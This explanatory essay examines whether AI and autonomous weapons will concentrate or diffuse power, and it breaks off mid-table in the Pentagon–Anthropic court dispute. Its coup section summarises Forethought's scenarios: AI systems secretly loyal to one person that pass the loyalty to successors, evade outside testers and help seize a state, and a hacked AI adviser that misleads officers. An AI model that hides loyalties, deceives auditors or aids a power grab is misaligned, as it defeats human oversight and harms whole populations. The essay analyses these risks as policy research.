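# How autonomous systems could change the distribution of power among states, companies and armed groups

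## What would it mean for autonomous systems to redistribute power?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include a drone that finds its own way to a target and an AI agent, a program that takes a goal in plain language and does the skilled work of reaching it. These systems let their owners act with fewer people, which has led to two opposite expectations. One is that a single owner, such as a government, a company or a clique inside either, could end up in control of a country or even the world. The other is that the systems will spread so widely that rebels, cartels, small states and minor firms can hold out against powers that used to intimidate them.

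Autonomous systems could concentrate power in a single owner, partly because large projects could need far fewer people. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. An owner with enough AI agents could attempt projects on that scale without hiring that many people or persuading them that the project is a good idea. The strongest agents may also never go on sale, since companies already use some models that they have not released. And if AI speeds up AI research, whoever leads could pull further ahead.

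Falling prices are one reason to expect autonomous systems to have many owners. In *The Future of Power*, a talk at Chatham House in London, the political scientist Nye (2011) recalled that the price of computing fell a thousandfold in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Under President Carter, one-metre satellite images were an American secret and cost billions of dollars, but by 2011 anyone could find better ones on Google Earth for free. AI models could spread in a similar way. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND study, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) note that models will probably proliferate wherever their owners allow it, because they are mostly software and easy to upload and download.

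The two arguments are compatible, because both effects can occur in the same decade. Replacing a large workforce with machines favours whoever can afford the most of them, while cheap copying helps those who had none before. 80,000 Hours concedes that competition between developers could keep strong models available to ordinary customers, and Nye expected governments to survive but share influence with more actors.

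### Power, sovereignty and polarity

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that an actor can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability is based on. Power in this sense is relative because it depends on how well others can resist. If an army and a militia both acquire the same drones, both can do more than before, but neither may be any closer to getting its way. Diffusion is therefore the spread of a capability to many independent actors, which may or may not spread power as well. Concentration is a shift of power itself toward one actor or a very small group.

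In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs apply Weber's definition of power to AI and set three conditions for extreme concentration. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that corners a market with AI has concentrated power but falls far short of this definition.

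Weber also distinguished power from what the English translation calls imperative control, the probability that particular people will obey a particular command. A missile can destroy a village without anyone there obeying a command, but collecting taxes there every year requires obedience.

Sovereignty is final authority over a territory or people, backed by the ability to enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sovereignty* defines it at its core as "supreme authority within a territory" and stresses that authority is a right to command, which a bandit with a rifle does not have. The ability to enforce matters here because autonomous systems may change who has it. A government that has lost its monopoly of force in a valley, so that its police no longer dare to go there, may keep its right to command but have little ability to enforce it. Sovereignty also has an external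 side, since outsiders are not supposed to interfere. Well-armed groups inside a country weaken its internal sovereignty, and a foreign power with overwhelmingly powerful autonomous systems threatens its external sovereignty.

A unipolar world has one dominant centre of power, and a multipolar world has several that can resist one another. Nye thought the world of 2011 was both, and described it as three stacked chessboards. The top board was military relations among states, where the United States was the only superpower because only it could project force globally. The middle board was economic relations, where Europe, China and Japan balanced the United States. The bottom board was whatever crosses borders outside the control of governments, from financial flows to terrorism, and Nye thought neither term made sense there. Power has shifted since 2011, but a claim that AI will make the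 world unipolar still needs to specify which kind of power it means.

### The people who could refuse

Both expectations rest on an old observation about why people obey their rulers. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Hume was surprised at how easily the few govern the many, given that "Force is always on the side of the governed". He attributed this to opinion, meaning that people obey because they think the government is useful or has a right to rule. A Roman emperor might drive harmless subjects about like animals, but even he had to lead the praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

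Hume's "always" is too strong, because small bodies of armed men have held down large unarmed populations. Weber accepted that a regime can drop even the pretence of legitimacy where its subjects are helpless and its guards share the ruler's interests. But the guards still have to be willing. Weber wrote that ruling many people normally takes a staff that reliably carries out orders, and that a staff that serves only for material gain is relatively unstable. Custom, personal attachment and a belief that the ruler is entitled to command help make it more stable.

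A harsh enough regime can reduce the number of people whose consent it needs, though never to zero so far. Autonomous systems could reduce it much further. The AI company Anthropic cites this worry as a reason for one of the rules in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude models. People who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and when enough of them refused, the attempt failed. Advanced AI could do their work instead, which is why people worry about AI-enabled coups. Stead and Hobbs add to this list the inner circle of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who can turn on a head of state, and the boards and executives who can turn on the head of a company.

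Rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, in ordinary government and war as well as in coups. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) attributes much of states' care for their citizens to their need for labour, taxes and military service. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), avoiding worldwide nuclear war has depended on sufficient human control over the weapons, and it is an open question whether military AI systems could leave room for the same kind of disobedience.

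The degree of autonomy matters politically because it affects how many people can refuse to take part in an attack. A pilot who picks the target can still refuse to strike, even if software holds the drone's course. When the software also picks the target, the last person able to refuse is whoever sends the drone out, and one person may send out five hundred drones.

Like rulers, rebels and firms depend on people who can leave or turn against them. A rebel commander's fighters can desert or inform, and a company's engineers can quit or talk to a newspaper. Autonomous systems reduce this dependence for all three groups, so the reduction alone doesn't show which expectation is right. A dictator who no longer fears the guards is safer, but so is a guerrilla leader who no longer fears informers. For now, all of them still need people to make the chips, repair the drones and keep the electricity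 on.

### Building, running and deciding

An actor can "have AI" in several senses, and arguments about power often confuse them. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found similar confusion over "the democratisation of AI", which people used to mean wider use of AI, wider development, wider sharing of the profits or a wider say in governance. These goals sometimes conflict, and making AI more accessible does not achieve all of them. For questions of power, the useful distinction is between who can build a system, who can run it in large numbers and who decides what it does.

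A hypothetical AI agent does the whole job of a tax collector. It reads the accounts, works out what each household owes, sends the demand and freezes the bank account of anyone who does not pay.

Few organisations can build an autonomous system that requires training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. Suppose two companies manage it, and one publishes its work as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone with a suitable computer could then own such a model, even though only two companies have built one.

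Running the agent in large numbers takes compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. A finance ministry with forty million taxpayers may want thousands of copies working at once, which would require a data centre or a contract with somebody who owns one. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. A warlord who downloads the same agent and has a few good chips can run only a handful of copies, but that may be enough. One of Weber's examples of small-scale rule is a Bedouin chief who levies contributions from the caravans that pass his stronghold and needs followers to make them pay. With an agent to keep the books and drones to watch the road, he could need fewer followers.

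Suppose a president orders a tax ministry's AI agents to freeze the accounts of everyone who gave money to the opposition. Human tax collectors might leak the order or deliberately lose the paperwork. What the agents do depends on how the developer trained them, what instructions the ministry wrote, and who has the access to change either. Anthropic's constitution tries to settle such cases in advance by asking Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have historically needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. If the training works, agents running on Claude would refuse the order, but their refusal would depend on one company's training decision instead of the consciences of several thousand collectors. Anyone able to retrain the model may be able to undo that decision, including a warlord if the model's weights are publicly available.

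A few companies and states control what AI systems do, but they hold different kinds of power. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes a small number of private companies that decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. These powers have already come into conflict. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". It was about how Claude could be used, not about who could build it or who had the chips to run it.

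The number of actors that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, is a weak guide to who would gain power. Pavel and colleagues regard that number as a crucial determinant of AGI's effect on world politics, but their scenarios include the same three outcomes whether many actors develop it or a single actor leads: the United States gains power, its adversaries do, or both lose it. In two further scenarios, one for each case, someone halts development altogether. The researchers tested the scenarios in 26 interviews and chose them for their impact rather than their likelihood, so the scenarios show which combinations are conceivable but don't indicate how likely they are.

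### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected 362 responses to a survey about AI and world order in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 46 percent of respondents expect continued concentration, with two or three actors able to develop frontier models, and 54 percent expect diffusion to dozens of states and non-state actors.

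The respondents answered on a slider that ran from zero, for two or three capable actors, to 100, for dozens. The published percentages appear to be the shares of answers on each side of the midpoint. Somebody who expected a dozen developers would have had to answer somewhere in between, but only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60, and the answers clustered toward the two ends. Brandt and Segal suggest that the experts may disagree about whether scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add compute and data, will hold. Or they may mean different things by "diffusion".

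Age divides the sample sharply.

| Age of respondents | Number | Expect concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 49 | 65 | 61 percent |
| 50 to 64 | 64 | 53 percent |
| 65 and older | 95 | 32 percent |

About 57 percent of respondents in the two younger groups combined chose concentration. The overall majority for diffusion therefore depends on the oldest respondents, who were 41 percent of those who gave their age. A younger membership might well have produced a majority for concentration.

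The Council recruited respondents by email from its own members and those of a partner network of foreign-policy institutes. Of the respondents who gave a location, 84 percent were based in North America. About 73 percent rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, compared with 39 percent for the technical side of AI. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what the American foreign-policy establishment expects, but very little evidence of what technical experts elsewhere expect, such as chip engineers in Shenzhen.

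The slider question also covered only the first level, who can develop frontier AI. Dozens of developers could all rent from the same few data-centre owners, or work under one government's orders. Respondents may not have distinguished between the levels. More than 65 percent thought that a major open-source frontier release would cause capabilities to diffuse, although a release adds users immediately and developers only later, if at all. On other questions, respondents leaned towards concentration. A little more than half expected the economic gains to go to a few in the most developed economies, and nearly 70 percent expected the frontier laboratories to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actor. Some respondents probably expect dozens of developers but also expect most of the money and influence to stay with a few of them.

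## What makes a technology strengthen one owner or many?

Foreign-policy experts disagree about how far AI will spread, but writers on war have long looked for rules about whether an invention strengthens a few owners or many. The best-known rule comes from George Orwell's October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. Orwell complained that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons, but hardly anyone had asked how hard the bomb was to make.

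Orwell thought that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon of an age is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He therefore called tanks, battleships and bombers "inherently tyrannical", and rifles and hand grenades "inherently democratic". A simple weapon, he wrote, "gives claws to the weak" as long as nobody has found a way to counter it.

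Firearms were Orwell's main evidence. Workshops almost anywhere could make the flintlock musket, and Orwell thought it made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could make it, smugglers could carry it easily and it used little ammunition. This let Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Later weapons favoured industrial states. Orwell counted five states able to wage war on a large scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. He thought three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to build the atomic bomb, so he expected two or three super-states that would never use it on each other, and subject peoples with no power to revolt.

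The great powers did avoid all-out war with one another, but the subject peoples revolted anyway. Within about thirty years most colonies in Asia and Africa were independent, and some, such as Algeria and Vietnam, had fought armies with tanks and bombers. A nuclear bomb could destroy a province but was useless for governing it. Orwell's rule depends on identifying the dominant weapon, which may be different in a rebellion than in a war between great powers.

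### How many people a weapon needs

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski used the term "military participation ratio" for the share of a population that serves in war, and argued that a high ratio tends to make a society more equal. A ruler who needs every farmer to fight has to offer the farmers something in return, while one who needs only a few hundred armoured horsemen can let them live off everyone else.

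Taking part in war does not make people free. *Stanislav Andreski*, a commentary on the blog Liberty and Power, describes Andreski as pessimistic about the broader trends and his account as linking mass mobilisation with high subordination and cohesion. Soldiers under strict discipline may win pensions but little say in government.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested a related claim, that conscription leads to democracy. Their data run from 1817 to about 2000. To study the right to vote, they looked only at countries where some men still lacked it, which left 1,371 country-years and 47 times a government extended the vote to more classes. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only during wartime.

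Timing helps separate two explanations for the link between conscription and the vote. If rulers trade votes for military service, the effect should be strongest in wartime, when conscripts are risking their lives. If rulers fear a revolt by armed men, it should be strongest just after a war, when the troops come home, and it should bring other democratic reforms too. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and democratisation beyond the vote, and no sign that conscript armies protect democracies from coups. These findings fit the trade better than the fear of revolt. But 47 cases is a small sample, and a state can conscript only a small part of its population, so the study supports a much narrower idea than Andreski's.

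### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption capacity theory holds that how fast an innovation spreads and whom it helps depend on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. An army may be able to afford a weapon but be unable to reorganise itself around it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI.

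Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were attached to their battleships and saw aircraft mainly as spotters for the guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Money was not always the obstacle, since every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together.

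*The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz's 2010 book, covers innovations that required different amounts of money and organisational change, according to Chavez's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Carrier warfare required a great deal of both, so most naval powers stopped competing, sided with the United States or relied on submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganisation, and they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing required little money but a drastic change in how a group worked. Older groups that had done well without it, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

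The suicide-bombing case is disputed. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that Horowitz's statistics on 233 terrorist groups measured a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006. A group that began in 1983 and lasted one year therefore counted as 23 years old. Also, 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing appeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and may have formed to use the tactic. But Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation matters in general, and in separate work they found that it limits the spread of drone warfare. Even the United States, which has the world's largest military budget, has trouble with organisation. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, counts eight bottlenecks facing its armed forces, using autonomous drones as the example.

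### Offence, defence and the size of the contest

A technology can also change the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis made this idea central to the study of war. A small state can hold off a large one when defence is cheaper, because conquest becomes too expensive. If attack is cheaper, even states that want peace have reason to fear one another, and each may be tempted to strike first.

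Cheap attacks can help the strong as well as the weak. They help a guerrilla who wants to blow up a refinery, but also a government that wants to drive the guerrilla out of the hills.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the balance between offense and defense can shift just because both sides spend more. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a defender who doubles its length gets much more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's plan in 1940 depended on that gap.

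They found the same pattern in a model of software flaws. Suppose that a program has N undiscovered flaws, and that an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

When an attacker and a defender both search harder for flaws, the extra effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, meaning ones the defender has not found. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten.

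With missiles, the attacker probably gains as both sides add weapons. Suppose each incoming missile meets one interceptor, which destroys it 80 percent of the time. Out of ten missiles, two get through on average, and out of a thousand, two hundred do. To keep that number from growing, the defender would have to launch so many interceptors that they would start to get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender.

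Later work suggests that heavy spending on both sides helps defenders only under certain conditions. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders must actually spend the money to benefit. A large software company probably will, but a small hospital with old computers may not. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker whose AI works partly by eroding the defences. Each addition to the defences therefore also gives the attacker more to erode, and a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it. Some fields may favour attackers whatever the defender spends. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still cannot easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one.

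### Six tests

Together these theories suggest five tests for any technology. Remote control over digital products adds a sixth, which hardly arose with muskets.

1. Entry cost: how much must an owner spend before the first one works? A high figure favours states and large companies.
2. Cost per unit: how much does each further one cost? A low figure lets weak actors own a few and rich actors own enormous numbers.
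3. People needed: how many people have to cooperate, and could therefore refuse? A low number helps rulers and rebels alike.
4. Ease of copying: can others reproduce it from commercial parts or files? Horowitz expects purely military technology to spread more slowly than technology with a civilian market.
5. Offence or defence: for a particular target, does the attack cost more or less than stopping it?
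6. Remote switch-off: can the maker disable it, or cut off access to it, after somebody else has started using it?

Entry cost mostly affects who can build a system, while cost per unit and the number of people needed affect who can run it in large numbers. The ability to switch a system off remotely affects who decides what it does. The closest equivalent in Orwell's day was control of the ammunition supply, since a rebel who ran out of cartridges depended on whoever supplied them.

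| Test | Fighter squadron | Modified hobby drone | Frontier training run | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | Very high | Low | Very high | Low, once somebody else has paid for the training |
| Cost per unit | Very high | Low | Low for each extra copy of the finished model | Low, though a million copies need data centres |
| People needed | Many, including pilots and mechanics | Few, but usually a pilot for each drone in flight | Few for what it produces, but very skilled | One |
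| Ease of copying | Hard | Easy | Hard without the chips | Very easy |
| Offence or defence | Either | Mostly attack | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |
| Remote switch-off | Partly, by withholding parts and updates | Rarely, once the owner has replaced the software | Yes, if users reach the model through the developer's servers | No |

The fighter squadron comes closest to clearly concentrating power, because its cost and complexity favour rich states, but it still needs hundreds of people who could refuse orders. Replacing the pilots with software would reduce that number, and the squadron would still be too expensive for rebels.

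Hobby drones are cheap and easy to copy, which should favour many owners over one, but armies can buy them as cheaply as militias can. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 90 countries and numerous non-state actors now operate drones of some kind. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn (2026) note that a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and the Iranian drone it shoots down about $35,000. They think cheap precision weapons have given weaker states new options, and could do the same for the strongest states if those states invest. Choussat (2026) explains that battlefield drones still depend on human pilots because software cannot reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. A militia with five hundred drones and twenty pilots therefore cannot send them all out at once. Better autonomy would remove that limit for both the militia and its opponents.

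When a developer publishes the weights of a frontier AI model, others can copy the model and run it without having to train their own. This lowers the cost of entry because, as Horowitz noted in 2018, training an algorithm can take a great deal of computing hardware, while running the finished one takes far less. The developer also loses the ability to cut off access. Whether the technology favours attack or defence is unclear both before and after publication, since tools that detect software vulnerabilities can help attackers as well as defenders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

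The tests conflict even more when applied to a whole class of weapons. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, divides lethal autonomous weapons into homemade ones, factory-made ones available to anyone with enough money, and specialised ones that a few rich countries develop for particular targets. Homemade weapons are likely to spread most widely, but they are often fragile, and a single one matters little to a modern army. Specialised weapons are the least likely to spread but could do the most to upset relations between major powers.

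Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* similarly concludes that autonomy can help both offence and defence, because designers can add it to almost any weapon. Drone swarms may overwhelm air defences, while better software improves those defences. Kallenborn suspects that unreliable machines may favour defenders, who can more easily shape the battlefield to cause trouble for an attacker. For example, the Uran-9, an unmanned combat vehicle that Russia sent to Syria, struggled to spot enemies more than about two kilometres away and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving.

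### Objections to technological determinism

Historians have good reason to distrust technological determinism, the view that technology itself settles political outcomes. In 1962 the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup helped create feudalism. He reasoned that it let a horseman charge with a lance without falling off, and that rulers then granted land to support these expensive warriors. Critics replied that other peoples had used stirrups for centuries without becoming feudal.

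Gunpowder is also hard to classify. Orwell repeated the common claim that it helped the middle classes overthrow feudalism, but in another familiar account kings gained the most, because only they could afford the cannon that broke the barons' castles. Engineers then designed low, thick-walled fortresses that could withstand cannon for months. Historians still argue about whether the cost of these wars produced strong states or whether only states that were already strong could pay it.

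The machine gun was useful for attack when only one side had it, Horowitz notes, but it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War when both sides had it, along with barbed wire.

Political scientists have also criticised the idea of an offence-defence balance. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber, 2000) examines railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. It accepts that technology can occasionally favour attack or defence, but concludes that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on whether they go to war. In a later book, Lieber argued that greater mobility, from railways or tanks, could help defenders as well as attackers.

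In a review of Lieber's *War and the Engineers* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, Coletta objects that Lieber considers equipment separately from organisation and doctrine, and assumes that powerful armies soon find the best use for it. The German army went through years of reorganisation and experiment before its tanks broke through in France in 1940. Coletta's objection is close to Horowitz's theory, and it also weakens determinism, since the tank alone did not win the campaign. Lieber was also studying whether technology makes war more likely. His findings provide little evidence about who can afford to fight a war, so they mostly don't bear on the tests of cost and copying.

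A more basic problem is that there is no agreed way to measure the offense-defense balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe hold that it exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, and that it may differ depending on whether it is measured in money, forces or hardship. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether any meaningful balance exists once geography and human factors are considered alongside technology. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several rival meanings of the term, including stability, the extent of damage and the efficiency of an attack. It also questions how useful it is to decide which side the balance favours, since the aim of policy is to help defenders in either case.

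*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues against using conflict deaths over the centuries to measure the balance between offence and defence. Few people may die if a defender quickly surrenders to an overwhelming attacker, while millions may die in a successful defence.

The tests of entry cost and copying hold up best against these objections because they concern limits that clever organisation cannot easily remove. A cartel with excellent commanders still cannot train a frontier model without a huge supply of chips, and a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Within those limits, organisation and politics decide much of what happens, as they did with railways and carriers. The number of people needed also matters, though the evidence that rulers make concessions in return for service mainly concerns the vote in wartime.

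The offence-defence test is useful only for a specific attacker, a specific target and current prices, and even then the answer can change quickly. A drone that lets a militia hold a valley in spring may be much less useful by autumn if the army has found a cheap way to shoot it down.

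## How could a small group use AI to take control of a state?

A coup is an attempt by soldiers, officials or other insiders to seize a government by force or the threat of force. The group that plans one is usually small, but it needs many other people to join in, or at least not to resist. In a coup, the number of people required to operate a technology therefore matters more than its price.

### Why plotters need other people

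In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most of the officers told Singh that they chose the side that looked more likely to win, because they had themselves and their soldiers to think about, and that their politics had little to do with it. Singh found that neither superior weapons nor officers' political preferences explained who won.

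Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else chooses. An officer who hears gunfire near the palace can't easily tell whether the plotters are winning, and has to guess what other officers will do while they are guessing too. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* emphasises that picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh relies on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning things that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. A radio broadcast can create common knowledge because officers in every barracks hear it at once and know that the others have heard it.

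Suppose there are ten battalions around a capital, and each commander will join a coup only if at least five others are certain to. If nobody is certain to join, nobody does, even if all ten commanders despise the government. If machines that obey the president replace five of the battalions, those five will take part whatever anyone expects. That meets the threshold for each of the five human commanders, so they all join too, including any who would have preferred to defend the constitution. The machines add to the president's firepower and also remove the remaining officers' uncertainty about who will win.

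### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how AI could free plotters from this problem. It concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when it was published. These systems would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers entirely. If such a system needed only about as much computation as a human brain, AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

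One danger is a workforce of machines loyal to a single leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robot soldiers quickly because of tension with a rival power. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first, so it is unclear which they would obey if the head of state gave an illegal order.

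Designing military robots to refuse illegal orders is hard because they would have to judge what is illegal, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about that. Generals may also not want to trust a machine with the decision. Forethought notes that militaries in 2025 designed their AI systems only to follow instructions and left legal compliance to human operators, which works only as long as there are enough of them.

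Control of the civil administration matters as well as control of the armed forces. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff to investigate everyone. A leader could use cheap AI labour to enforce tax or building rules strictly against political opponents, and to replace officials in bodies that are supposed to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

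An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or ministry while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this, because the company's AI systems will increasingly build their own successors and could pass the loyalty on. There is little evidence for this so far. Researchers have trained a model to hide its aims, but in 2025 the deception was crude and easy to discover. Better AI should also help auditors, so it is uncertain whether hiding a loyalty will stay easier than finding it. Auditors are at a disadvantage if the company they are inspecting has much stronger AI than they do, or refuses to show them how it trained its models.

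Finally, a few people could have the best systems to themselves. The models that companies don't release may include those best at hacking or designing weapons. Within a company, access could narrow further as AI systems replace the researchers who now work with unreleased models. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use to save time, and a head of state could demand it for national security.

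### One path from start to finish

Forethought uses a story set in 2030 to show how these dangers combine. In the story, the US government puts frontier AI development under a single authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Once Reeves has an AI system that can improve itself, he gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can consult proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and Reeves gives the order.

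In this scenario, each generation of AI passes its secret loyalty to Reeves on to the next. Outside testers miss it because no other organisation has AI good enough to detect it. Soon the armed forces are using drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals cannot countermand the order, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

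Reeves acquires the means to seize power for reasons that sound respectable, and only later develops the motive. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power would be opportunists like him, so it thinks even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent many attempts.

The story requires at least five things to happen: the government centralises AI, nobody stops Reeves from replacing his staff, no test detects the hidden loyalty, the armed forces rely on his systems, and the robots work on the day. If each independently had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent, rising to about 33 percent if each had an 80 percent chance. But the steps are not independent, because a large enough lead in AI would help Reeves with nearly all of them. Multiplying separate guesses could therefore make the story look less likely than it is.

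A group could also take control without some of these steps. An attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over military robots that have no hidden loyalties, especially if most of them ran the same software from one developer. A company with a huge robot workforce could build its own weapons before anyone noticed.

One of Forethought's scenarios requires no robot soldiers and bears directly on Singh's theory. Most officers in an army have come to rely on the same AI adviser for strategic advice. A few conspirators hack it and use it to tell all these officers simultaneously that the coup has broad support and is virtually certain to succeed. The message works like a broadcast from a captured radio station, except that officers trust the adviser and may be asking it what to do.

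A leader might also take power without anything that looks like a coup. Hadshar described a gradual takeover in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and voters who are getting richer choose whoever offers them the best material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear and believe. Because nobody announces the takeover, there may never be a moment when everyone knows that it is time to resist.

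### Which routes are most likely?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

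| Route | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All routes together | About 23 percent |
| Routes involving a head of government | More than half of the total |
| Routes involving only an AI company leader | About 8 percent |

The two largest single routes both involve a head of government. Either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. This total covers more than coups, because a dictator who wins the AI race already controls a state.

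These figures are guesses with wide ranges. According to nonplus, they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. They are also conditional on the two assumptions. Someone who sees a 60 percent chance that both hold would get about 14 percent from this scenario, plus whatever risk remains if either fails. Forethought's 2025 report did not assume that alignment would succeed. It warned that a plotter could unknowingly rely on AI systems with aims of their own, seize power, and then lose it to those systems.

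The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages because it rests on an argument that others can check. A head of government starts with an army, a police force and a legal claim to obedience. The leader of a company has none of these and must overcome a government that can see the company growing and has the means to stop it. No company earns even 1 percent of the world's GDP, according to 80,000 Hours, so for now any company would start far behind.

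### Can a government stop an AI company?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is a partial test of this argument. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

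According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then gave Anthropic a deadline on 24 February, telling it to accept by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

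Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

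| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
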